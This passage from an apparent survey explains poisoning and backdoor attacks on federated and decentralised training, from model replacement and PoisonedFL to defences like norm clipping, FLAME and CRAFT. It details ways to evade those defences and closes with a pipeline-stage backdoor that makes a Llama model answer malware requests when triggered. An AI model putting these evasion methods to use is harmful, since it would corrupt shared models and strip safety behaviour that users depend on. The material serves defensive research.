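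The second experiment tested next-word prediction, which phone keyboards use. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of language model, with 10 million parameters. The clients were about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. With a server learning rate of 800, the scaling factor was again about 100. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single update again brought the success rate to nearly 100%, and even a fairly poor backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. One update could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and reduce main-task accuracy by less than 1%.

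An attacker who controls several clients has more chances to take part in training. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients matched data poisoning with 20%. On next-word prediction, where accuracy on ordinary text peaks at about 20%, model replacement with 0.01% of the clients (about eight) had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed about 2,000 clients (2.5%) for the same effect according to the paper's results, but 400 according to its introduction. On either figure, model replacement needed at most a fiftieth as many.

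The image result comes from a narrow test. The researchers held back only three photographs of each trigger feature for testing, and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. They also gave every photograph with the trigger to the attacker. According to the paper, the attack still works if honest clients have similar photographs, but the backdoor doesn't last as long.

### Keeping the update ordinary

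A server that examines updates could easily spot one that is 100 times too large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore extended the attacker's loss function, in a method they call constrain-and-scale:

loss = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

L_task measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor examples together. L_anomaly is whatever measure the server might use to find outliers, such as the distance or the angle between the submitted model and the current one. The attacker chooses α, between 0 and 1, to balance the two aims, and scales the result after training. This assumes the attacker knows which test the server applies.

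A simpler method worked better against a server that checks only the size of updates. The attacker trains without the penalty and scales the update up to the largest size the server accepts. An attacker can also spread the attack across several malicious clients. With five of the 100 clients in a round, the attacker kept each update within the range of honest updates and still reached a 50% success rate on next-word prediction.

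Differences among honest clients make inspection harder. In one test on CIFAR-10, the shared model was already 91% accurate, yet 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model that was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing. A server that rejected inaccurate models would have rejected those contributions too.

### Boosting and alternating minimisation

A few months later, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single attacker who tried to make the model label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This kind of targeted error is a smaller goal than a backdoor. In the main experiment, ten clients held equal shares of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, and all ten took part in every round.

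The attacker trained on the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten to undo the server's division by ten. Bhagoji and colleagues call this explicit boosting. The shared model's confidence in the wrong label rose from 63% in the second round to 99% in the fourth, and the model still learned to classify other pictures well. When the attacker instead added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training data and did not boost the update, the attack had no effect.

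The boosted update was easy to detect, however. A server could add each client's update to the current model separately and measure the accuracy of the result, or compare the distances between updates. To pass both checks, the attacker minimised a combined loss:

λ · L_target + L_train + ρ · ‖Δ − Δ̄‖

L_target is the loss on the sandal with its false label, L_train is the ordinary loss on the attacker's own data, and Δ̄ is the other clients' average update in the previous round. The weights λ and ρ set the balance between the terms. With a tolerance of 10%, this version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, while the plain boosted update never passed.

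Alternating minimisation separates the two aims. The attacker trains briefly towards the false label and multiplies only that change by λ, then takes ten steps that reduce the ordinary loss and the distance from the honest average. The attacker repeats this cycle several times before sending an update. This evaded both checks in almost every round, but the error took longer to appear, with confidence in the false label at 17% in the second round and 88% in the fourth. In a test on census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, plain boosting reduced accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. With alternating minimisation, accuracy stayed at 84% and the model still gave the wrong answer with about 70% confidence.

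Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement fails before the model has converged. This follows from the arithmetic, since honest clients' changes do not cancel out early in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that an attacker who boosts its update has to take part in every round, because the error soon disappears from the model. Bhagoji and colleagues' test with 100 clients partly supports this, since the error was sometimes missing after rounds with only honest clients. Both groups got past Krum, which selects a single client's update, so the attacker can skip most of the scaling.

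### Limits on update size

These attacks relied on large updates, so an obvious reply was to limit their size. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this at Google with McMahan, who had helped to invent federated averaging. Norm clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a limit M and leaves the others alone:

Δ → Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

A limit of 10 reduces the message of 2,500 in the bus model to 10, so the prediction moves by 0.1 minutes instead of 25.

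Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest clients might hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. One attacker took part in every round, knew the limit on update length and trained within it. A limit of 3 stopped the attack. It caused almost no loss of accuracy, because in most rounds about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but adding a little random noise to the model reduced the attack's success further. The noise is a weak form of differential privacy, a technique that normally adds enough noise to conceal any one client's data.

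Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded by choosing different inputs for the backdoor. Their attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, as trucks. Honest clients had almost nothing in their data to correct this, so the attacker could plant the backdoor gradually with small updates. During training, the attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a set distance of the shared one. With one attack every ten rounds and a well-chosen distance, the backdoor got past norm clipping, weak noise and three robust aggregation rules.

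Simple data poisoning also succeeded against norm clipping, although both groups had found it almost useless in federated learning in 2018. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to attackers who trained on too few rare examples. The attack remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of the Southwest photographs with correct labels.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, reconciled the two results by comparing common inputs with rare ones. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median update size and tested it on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. With this limit, a single scaled update failed on both kinds of input. An attacker who took part in every round had a success rate below 10% on common inputs, but on rare inputs the rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made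 them behave like rare ones, which helps explain why unusual triggers work. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could take part so regularly in large systems, where the server selects clients at random.

The limit also removed much of model poisoning's advantage over data poisoning, as the cap on changes did in the bus model. On common inputs, data poisoning succeeded at least 60% as often as model poisoning when both attackers controlled the same share of clients.

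A limit on update size barely reduces accuracy if it is close to the size of honest updates. A much tighter limit forces honest clients to shrink their updates, which slows training. Honest updates also get smaller as the model converges, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues therefore tied their limit to the median.

The defence has been less successful on language. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that three backdoors in a Reddit next-word task still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time under a limit of 10. Adding noise reduced two of these rates to 57% and 55%, but main-task accuracy fell from 20% with clipping alone to 17%. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attacker that changes only the parameters representing rare words.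 A limit that did not reduce ordinary accuracy slowed this attack slightly, but its final success rate was nearly the same as without the limit. Tighter limits weakened both the backdoor and the model. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that the settings that stopped their attack greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues also found that stronger noise stopped their attack but reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on other images. Krum never selected an update from an honest client that had photographs of these planes. A defence that suppresses unusual updates can therefore also stop the model from learning about unusual users.

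### Why backdoors fade

Most early backdoors faded once the attacker stopped. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with the example of a backdoor that depends on one parameter. If honest clients' examples also depend on that parameter, their updates may unintentionally move it back, so the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round. This fits what Bagdasaryan and colleagues had observed in a model trained on Reddit posts. About 94% of that model's parameters represented individual words, and each client updated only those for the words in its own posts, so backdoors with rare trigger sentences tended to last longer.

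In Neurotoxin, the attacker avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. Since clients receive the shared model, an attacker can calculate how much each parameter changed in the previous round. Most of the change is in a small share of the parameters. At every training step, the attacker sets its own gradient to zero for the few percent that changed most. The remaining parameters resemble v in the bus model, which ordinary trips never changed, except that here the honest gradients are small rather than exactly zero.

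Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack that its success rate stayed above 50%. The server used norm clipping throughout. In the Reddit experiments, ten of 8,000 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious during the attack. The backdoors made the model complete phrases about groups of people with insults.

| Task | Rounds of attack | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
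|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, place-name triggers | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Next word, one-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10, one class mislabelled | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Neurotoxin works only if the attacker leaves itself enough parameters to change. For the place-name triggers with 80 rounds of attack, the backdoor's lifespan was 44 rounds under the ordinary attack. Putting 5% of the parameters off limits raised the lifespan to 197 rounds, but it was only 49 rounds with 25% off limits and six with 45%. Main-task accuracy on Reddit barely changed under either attack. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 67.5% to 62.3% during the Neurotoxin attack and to 65.2% during the ordinary one, and later recovered in both cases.

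Neurotoxin made little difference on GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, because ordinary backdoors already lasted much longer there than in the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues infer that backdoors are harder to erase from models with more capacity. Weak noise cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, a larger drop than the ordinary attack's, which went from 17 to 13. The noise reaches every parameter, including those that honest clients leave alone.

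Later attacks lasted longer in the experiments that introduced them. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during 100 rounds, and the success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. The attack makes the internal features of triggered inputs resemble those of the target class, so honest training is less likely to undo the backdoor. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds and found that its backdoor persisted while Neurotoxin's gradually declined.

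A more recent experiment shows that a weaker attack can outlast a stronger one. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video across four clients, one of them malicious. The trigger was poor lighting, and the attacker changed only the parameters that training had updated least. When the attacker acted in every round, the detector missed up to 77% of triggered incidents, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 7.5%. With occasional attacks, it missed up to 57%, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2%. In one comparison, the miss rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after occasional attacks and 53 after continuous ones. The attacker had plenty of data and made up a quarter of the clients, a far larger share than in the Reddit experiments. The miss rate also includes incidents that the detector would have missed without an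 attack.

### Secure aggregation and inspection

Norm clipping requires the server to know how large each update is, and secure aggregation is designed to hide that. In a simple version, two phones share a secret random number, say 700, as a mask. One phone adds it to its change of +2 and sends 702, while the other subtracts it from its change of −1 and sends −701. The total is still 1, but neither message reveals the phone's own change. Real protocols use many such masks and can still work when some phones drop out.

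The masks also hide an attacker's change of 2,500. The server can no longer clip individual updates, compute a median or run Krum, and it cannot trace a suspicious total to a particular client. It can still add noise to the total and test the combined model, but a backdoored model does well on ordinary tests. Asking clients to clip their own updates wouldn't help, because a malicious client could ignore the request.

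Turning off secure aggregation also weakens privacy, because individual updates can reveal what is in a client's data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore regard inspecting updates as incompatible with the privacy that federated learning promises, and Zhang and colleagues say that deployed systems do not use detection defences for this reason. Researchers continue to develop such defences, however. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), for example, combines several signals from clients' updates, on the grounds that an attacker who suppresses one kind of anomaly tends to create another. Lycklama and colleagues try to limit the size of updates while preserving privacy, by having each client prove cryptographically that its hidden update is small enough. Such a proof would stop a single huge update, but not the slow attacks on rare inputs.

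Secure aggregation also doesn't protect clients from a malicious server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out that such a server can still alter the final model after combining the updates. Some protocols let clients verify the combination, but they still add a lot of overhead for language models with billions of parameters.

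## Experiments that degrade a model despite robust aggregation

An untargeted attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. One boosted update is enough if the server just averages the updates it receives. Most experiments therefore use robust aggregation, which would discard such an update, so the attacker has to send updates that resemble honest ones and still ruin the model. Researchers usually report the test error, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 90% with ten classes and 99% with a hundred.

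### Staying within the range of honest updates

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits the natural spread of honest updates. For each parameter j, the attacker takes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest updates, and every malicious client sends

μⱼ + z · σⱼ

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, set z to 0.74 when they compared this attack with others. If honest values follow a bell curve, 23% of them lie further out on the same side, so the malicious value is not an outlier. Suppose 80 honest and 20 malicious clients report to a server that takes the median. The malicious values all lie above the median, so they raise it until 62.5% of honest values fall below it, which is 0.32 standard deviations above the honest mean. A plain average would move by only 0.2 × 0.74,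 or 0.15 standard deviations. The attacker can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest, and it doesn't need to know the aggregation rule.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for an attacker who does know the rule. Let g be the combined update if every client behaves honestly, and g′ the combined update under attack. The attacker chooses its messages to maximise

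Σⱼ sⱼ · (gⱼ − g′ⱼ)

where sⱼ is +1 if the honest clients would raise parameter j and −1 if they would lower it. The attack therefore pushes each parameter as far as it can against its honest direction. An attacker who has the rule and all the honest updates can rehearse the aggregation on its own computer. Against Krum, for example, it can start with a large deviation and reduce it until Krum selects the malicious update.

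Min-Max, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, doesn't require the rule. The attacker starts from the honest mean ḡ and moves in a harmful direction p, such as the opposite of ḡ:

m = ḡ + γ · p

It makes γ as large as possible while keeping m no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The attacker needs the honest updates, or an estimate of them from its own clients. In the earlier example with honest values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the two most distant are 0.3 apart, so the attacker can submit a value as low as 0.9, which Krum accepted.

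The same limit allows much more harm in a large model, where small differences between honest updates add up to a large distance, as they did in the attack on Krum. If honest updates vary independently and equally in every parameter, the attacker can shift every parameter by about one standard deviation and stay within the limit.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, these attacks had fairly little effect against robust aggregation, even though the attacker could read every honest client's update. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained with the trimmed mean had a test error of 2.1% without an attack, 2.8% under *A Little Is Enough*, and 5.7% under both the Fang attack and Min-Max. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the error rose from 35% to about 50% under the Fang attack and Min-Max, and barely changed under *A Little Is Enough*.

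Confining the older attacks to part of the network can strengthen them. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) select a small subnetwork of important parameters, apply an existing attack such as Min-Max to it, and insert the result into an estimate of an honest update. They then adjust the sizes of both parts so the whole resembles an honest update. The method more than doubled error rates on average and in some cases raised them sevenfold.

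### Why earlier attacks cancel themselves out

Xie and colleagues suggest that older attacks are weak because the attacker plans only one round at a time. In the bus model, once the prediction is close to its final value, the phones the server happens to select may raise it in one round and lower it in the next. An attacker who always opposes them pushes the prediction down and then up, so the attacker's changes largely cancel out.

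A malicious update can change a parameter in the opposite direction to the round before. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the Fang attack did this to about 10% of parameters in the first 1,000 or so rounds, while the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. For MPAF, an attack in which fake clients push the shared model towards a random one, the share was above 35% throughout.

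In their own attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker tosses a coin once for each parameter, before the attack starts, to decide whether to raise or lower it in every round. If the attacker shifts a parameter by 0.01 per round, the shifts add up to 60 after 6,000 rounds. With a new coin toss every round, they would typically add up to less than 1. Honest clients pull the parameter back in both cases, but they have much more to undo when the direction is fixed.

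The direction can be random because a network that moves far enough in almost any direction stops working. The attacker therefore needs no training data. Each fake client sends, for parameter j,

Δⱼ = λ · vⱼ · sⱼ

where sⱼ is the fixed +1 or −1, vⱼ sets how much parameter j changes relative to the others, and λ sets the overall size. The attacker recalculates vⱼ and λ every round from the shared models that the server sends out:

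- For vⱼ, the attacker takes the last change in the shared model, subtracts its own message after rescaling it to the same length, and copies the relative sizes of what remains. The fake updates then change most the parameters that honest clients change most.
- λ is the length of the last change in the shared model multiplied by a factor c, which starts at 8.

The attacker also checks whether its updates are affecting the model. It counts how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, chance alone would produce about 500,000 matches, and would produce more than about 501,200 only 1% of the time. If the count is below that threshold, the attacker assumes that the server is filtering its updates and multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets c fall below 0.5.

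### PoisonedFL against eight defences

In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so one in six was fake. The server selected 10% of clients in each round, and training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The attacker did not know the defence or any genuine client's data or updates. The table gives the percentage test error without and with the attack for three of the five datasets. The Purchase dataset consists of shopping records in 100 classes.

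| Defence | How it works | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates that Krum scores well | 2 → 75 | 11 → 74 | 35 → 90 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 5 → 86 | 17 → 71 | 34 → 90 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme values for each parameter | 2 → 89 | 8 → 54 | 35 → 90 |
| Norm clipping | Limits the length of each update | 2 → 90 | 8 → 71 | 35 → 90 |
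| FLTrust | Favours updates that resemble one from the server's own clean data | 3 → 89 | 21 → 67 | 35 → 89 |
| FLAME | Groups clients' models by direction and drops suspicious groups | 3 → 89 | 12 → 28 | 38 → 80 |
| FLCert | Trains ten models on separate groups of clients and takes a vote | 3 → 88 | 18 → 44 | 38 → 90 |
| FLDetector | Removes clients whose updates are inconsistent over time | 5 → 90 | 17 → 99 | 34 → 90 |

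PoisonedFL defeated all eight defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though FLAME limited the damage on Purchase. The attack can work even when a defence rejects some malicious updates. On Purchase, Multi-Krum accepted about 32% of them and FLAME about 44%, and the accepted updates all pushed the model in the same direction. FLDetector looks for clients that behave inconsistently, but PoisonedFL's fake clients behave very consistently, so it classed them all as honest.

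The Fang attack did more damage than PoisonedFL on Purchase under the trimmed mean, raising the error to 70% compared with 54%, but its attacker knew the aggregation rule and every honest update. With fake clients reduced to 5% of the number of genuine ones, PoisonedFL still defeated six of the eight defences on CIFAR-10, all except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

Xie and colleagues then designed defences against their own attack. One looked for clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. It identified the fake clients accurately, but it found none once the attacker began to reverse about 8% of the signs, chosen at random each round, and gave those parameters almost no weight. Another looked for clients whose updates were too similar, and the attacker defeated it by adding random noise to each update. A third shortened the total distance the model had moved since training began.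 The error fell but stayed high because the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

The attack relies on enrolling fake clients, for example by simulating phones on a laptop. According to the supplement to the 2025 conference version, this is difficult when the clients are a few verified institutions, such as banks or hospitals.

### Attackers who do not communicate

An operator that verifies devices might catch fake clients. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) instead considers malware on genuine devices. Each infected device works without contacting the others or a control server. It has only its own data and training code, and the shared models it has received.

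The device first trains an honest model b, then sends

m = b − μ · b/‖b‖

The second term shrinks every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. All clients start a round from the same shared model, so their trained models are similar. The infected devices therefore push the shared model in nearly the same direction, which is probably why they do not need to coordinate. This direction also changes little between rounds, as in PoisonedFL.

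The device chooses μ based on how much each parameter of the shared model has changed in past rounds. Suppose one parameter changed by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The median is 2, and the median distance from it is 1. The device adds four of these distances to the median, which gives 6, and does the same for every parameter. μ is the length of the vector formed by the results. A common outlier test flags values more than about 5.2 of these distances from the median, so a value four distances away should not stand out.

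Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, with 20% of clients infected. Most experiments simulated a small federation in which every client took part in every round. One experiment used EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, with 50,000 clients, 500 of them selected per round. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for defences that also appear in the PoisonedFL results.

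| Defence | XFED, MNIST | XFED, CIFAR-10 | XFED, EMNIST | PoisonedFL, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 | 21 | 14 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 | 16 | 5 |
| FLAME | 79 | 68 | 68 | 4 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Accuracy collapsed under XFED when the server used FLAME, but fell much less with the older rules on MNIST. With the median, coordinated attacks did about as much damage on MNIST as XFED, with Fang lowering accuracy by 14 points and Min-Max by 11. The lack of communication therefore did little to weaken XFED. FLTrust was the only defence that consistently worked, but it requires the server to have clean data that represents the clients well. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the mix of classes in that data on Purchase, accuracy fell from 74% to 62%.

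The last column is hard to reconcile with the original PoisonedFL results. Xie and colleagues reported losses of 73 to 88 points on MNIST under their eight defences, while Mouri and colleagues found losses of 3 to 14 under theirs. The length of training may explain the difference, because PoisonedFL accumulates small shifts over thousands of rounds and at least one of the XFED experiments, on Fashion-MNIST, lasted only 250. The two groups also used different networks. The share of clients taking part in each round is a less likely explanation, because Xie and colleagues found it made almost no difference.

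### Semi-asynchronous training

In ordinary federated learning, the server waits for every selected client, so one slow client delays the rest. In semi-asynchronous training, the server combines updates at regular intervals, using whatever has arrived. Slow clients may then send updates based on an old version of the model. These updates differ from the others because they are out of date, which makes malicious updates harder to recognise.

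Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, built an attack that imitates such a slow client. It has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a "seed" model to give wrong answers.
2. It trains a separate model for each malicious client, partly to copy the seed and partly to give correct answers, until the loss is at most 2.5 times that of an honest model based on the oldest version still in use.
3. It rescales each malicious model so that its distance from the current shared model is at most 80% of that old model's distance.

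The second step is meant to pass accuracy and confidence tests, and the third to pass distance tests. The attacker needs to control some clients, preferably including a fast one, but doesn't need to know the defence.

Pang and colleagues simulated 60 clients, 12 of them malicious, and attacked only in the last 50 rounds of training. With data spread evenly among clients, accuracy fell by 13 to 59 points on Fashion-MNIST, 14 to 57 on CIFAR-10, and 11 to 24 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, depending on the defence. The median did worst on all three. When the attacker knew the type of defence, it could skip the steps it didn't need, and the losses on Fashion-MNIST rose to between 38 and 80 points. Six older attacks mostly reduced accuracy by less than five points on that dataset.

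That comparison favours PoiSAFL, because its malicious clients reply at every interval, while those in the older attacks replied at their natural speeds. Honest clients take between one and six intervals to reply, so on average the 48 honest clients send about 20 updates per interval and PoiSAFL's 12 malicious clients send 12. The attacker therefore supplies about 38% of the updates while controlling 20% of the clients. Even so, under FLARE, a defence that compares the layer before the output, simple data poisoning with false labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, twice as much as PoiSAFL did.

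### Defences published in 2026

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others. Against such attackers, a defence that always removes a fixed share of updates removes too many or too few. The server has at least two clients that are known to be honest. It projects every update onto the two directions in which the updates differ most, then groups points that lie close together. The distance between two known honest clients sets the threshold for closeness.

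Updates from honest clients with unusual data may fall outside the main group. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server groups the updates and artificial points together. These points can connect an unusual honest update to the group, while distant updates stay out. The server averages only the real updates in the final group.

The EnCAgg threat model assumes that attackers do not know the aggregation rule. An attacker who knew the rule could try to hide its changes in directions that the plane leaves out. This would be difficult if many malicious clients made the same large change, because that change would become one of the two main directions. Small changes, repeated over many rounds as in PoisonedFL, might be easier to hide.

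CRAFT, a defence from September 2026, uses traces left by compression. Clients often compress updates to save bandwidth, losing some detail. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) argue that honest and malicious updates lose detail in different ways. Their server decompresses each update, rescales it and compresses it again with settings that it controls. It then records five numbers:

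- the relative error that compression introduces
- the mean squared error
- the change in the update's direction
- the change in the share of values near zero
- the reduction in file size

Clients whose numbers are far from the majority's get less weight in a weighted median. The server measures everything itself, so a malicious client cannot simply report false numbers.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with nine malicious clients out of 25, on three datasets and against six standard attacks. It was the most accurate method in seven of the 18 combinations, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, which makes honest updates more alike than they would be on real phones.

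Standard attacks aren't designed to leave normal compression traces, so they don't test CRAFT against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could run the same compressor on its own update and adjust the update until the five numbers looked ordinary, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty for looking unusual. Five numbers place few restrictions on an update with millions of parameters. Shome and Eiers argue that an attack strong enough to matter will tend to change the numbers noticeably. They prove that honest and malicious updates separate under certain conditions, but not that every harmful update meets those conditions.

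### Small datasets and high attacker shares

The same attack can do little damage in one experiment and severe damage in another. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested older attacks with at least 1,000 clients, of whom the server sampled 10% per round. Under the trimmed mean, the *A Little Is Enough* attack left an error of 5% on MNIST but 73% on CIFAR-10. In the PoisonedFL experiments, the same attack under the same rule left the CIFAR-10 error almost unchanged, at 35%. Zhao and colleagues used ResNet18, a much deeper network than the small one in the PoisonedFL experiments. Small shifts can be hidden across more parameters in a larger network, which may explain part of the difference.

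Most of these experiments use images at most 32 pixels wide and networks that are small by current standards, so they don't show how the attacks would affect a large language model. Results on MNIST understate the danger if hidden shifts do more harm in larger networks, but the evidence that they do is weak because it comes from two experiments with different set-ups.

Experiments with high attacker shares probably exaggerate the danger. In a system with a million phones, a 20% share means 200,000 compromised devices, and critics doubt that an attacker could control so many. Some attacks need a smaller share. Mouri and colleagues found that on MNIST, 5% was enough for XFED to defeat FLAME and four other defences, though that would still mean 50,000 of the million phones.

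A successful attack proves that a defence can fail under the conditions tested, but failed attacks are weaker evidence that it works, because a better attack may exist. When Xie and colleagues tested the median on MNIST, seven older attacks raised the error by at most four percentage points. PoisonedFL, which used less information than most of them, raised it by 82 points.

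## Experiments on language models trained across untrusted machines

Most of the federated experiments used models small enough for a phone. A large language model needs far more memory and computing power, so a group that trains one outside a data centre has to divide the work among many machines. The way the group divides the work determines what a malicious participant can change.

### Why groups use strangers' machines

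Only a few companies can build or rent the clusters that train the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), linked by a very fast network. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that universities, independent researchers and private individuals also own many GPUs, but these are scattered, unreliable and connected only by the internet. Their company, Pluralis Research, used such machines to train Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and 330 contributed machines took part over 40 days, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a data-centre baseline.

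Some projects also pay contributors or give them a stake in the finished model. This attracts more machines, but it gives people a reason to fake the work.

### Splitting the data

In data parallelism, each participant trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data, much as in federated learning. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this design to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant needed at least eight data-centre GPUs. Participants trained independently for 30 steps, then sent the resulting change in the parameters, compressed more than 146-fold.

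A participant in such a run controls every number in the update it sends, so the attacks on federated learning apply. Covenant-72B had two main protections. A validator added a sample of the updates to the model one at a time and measured how much each reduced the loss on small batches of text. It used these scores and some quicker checks to choose which updates to include in the round. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median length, so nobody could replace the model with one huge update.

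The validator's test should catch an update that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but a backdoor planted slowly through rare inputs may get past both protections, as in federated learning.

In federated fine-tuning, clients adapt an already trained language model to their own data, often by training only an adapter, and a server averages the results. The proof that one client can dictate the result of a linear average applies to adapters as well as whole models, but it doesn't show how much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a client could remove in practice.

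### Splitting the model into stages

Data parallelism requires each participant to fit the whole model in memory, which rules out most consumer GPUs. Sending a full set of updates for a model with billions of parameters can also take tens of minutes over a home connection. Pipeline parallelism avoids the memory problem by splitting the model into stages (seven for Pluralis-8B). Each stage is a group of consecutive layers, and each participant holds one stage.

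Suppose the bus model is split into two stages, run by different participants, and predicts a trip's length from its number of stops. For a trip with 4 stops, stage A multiplies 4 by its parameter, a = 2, and sends the result, 8, to stage B. Stage B multiplies 8 by its parameter, b = 2.5, and predicts 20 minutes. The values that a stage sends forward, here the 8, are called activations.

If the trip really took 40 minutes, the error is −20. The gradient for b is −20 × 8 = −160, so with a learning rate of 0.001, b rises to 2.66. Stage B also sends stage A an activation gradient, which is how the loss changes with the activation B received, −20 × 2.5 = −50. Stage A multiplies this by its own input, 4, to get −200, and a rises to 2.2.

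If the holder of stage A sends −8 instead of 8, stage B predicts −20 minutes, so the error is −60 and the gradient for b is −60 × −8 = 480. The update lowers b to 2.02 when it should have raised it. Stage B's holder followed the procedure and used the right trip time, but still made its own parameter worse. A false activation gradient can corrupt an earlier stage's update in the same way.

The holder of a stage can also overwrite the stage's parameters. In Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, each worker calculates the gradients for its own stage and applies them itself, so the gradients never leave its machine. Several workers hold copies of the same stage and have their parameters averaged every 20 steps. The averaging dilutes one worker's tampering, but an attacker could offset this by scaling up the change beforehand, as in model replacement, if nothing detects it. Agora checks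 contributors' software before admitting them, and only the company's machines calculate the averages.

A worker in a middle stage receives and returns lists of numbers and never sees the training text, so it can't plant a trigger word in the data or mislabel an example. But it can poison the model by changing the parameters directly.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

The first published attack on pipeline parallelism, in 2024, flipped the signs of activations and sent noise backwards. This made the whole model worse, so anyone watching the loss would notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues instead used a middle stage of the pipeline to plant a backdoor that barely affected the loss.

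Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on conversations about finance. Four participants each held a quarter of the model's layers, and one of them, the attacker, held the second quarter. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help making malware, whenever they ended with a trigger word.

The attacker prepared the backdoor before the joint training began. Since the original model was public, the attacker could run all of it privately and train the second stage to respond to the trigger, leaving the other three unchanged. The difference between the altered stage's parameters and the original ones was the change that produced the backdoor. During the joint fine-tuning, the attacker did the assigned work but also added this difference to the stage's parameters in small portions.

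Ersoy and colleagues tested the resulting model on harmful requests held out of training, with another language model judging whether each reply was safe. A model fine-tuned without an attack replied safely to 80% of the requests. With the trigger, the attacked model replied safely to only 6%. The attack success rate was therefore 94%, though a fifth of the requests got a harmful reply even without an attack. The loss on finance conversations was almost the same with and without the attack, so it would have given the other participants no reason to suspect one.

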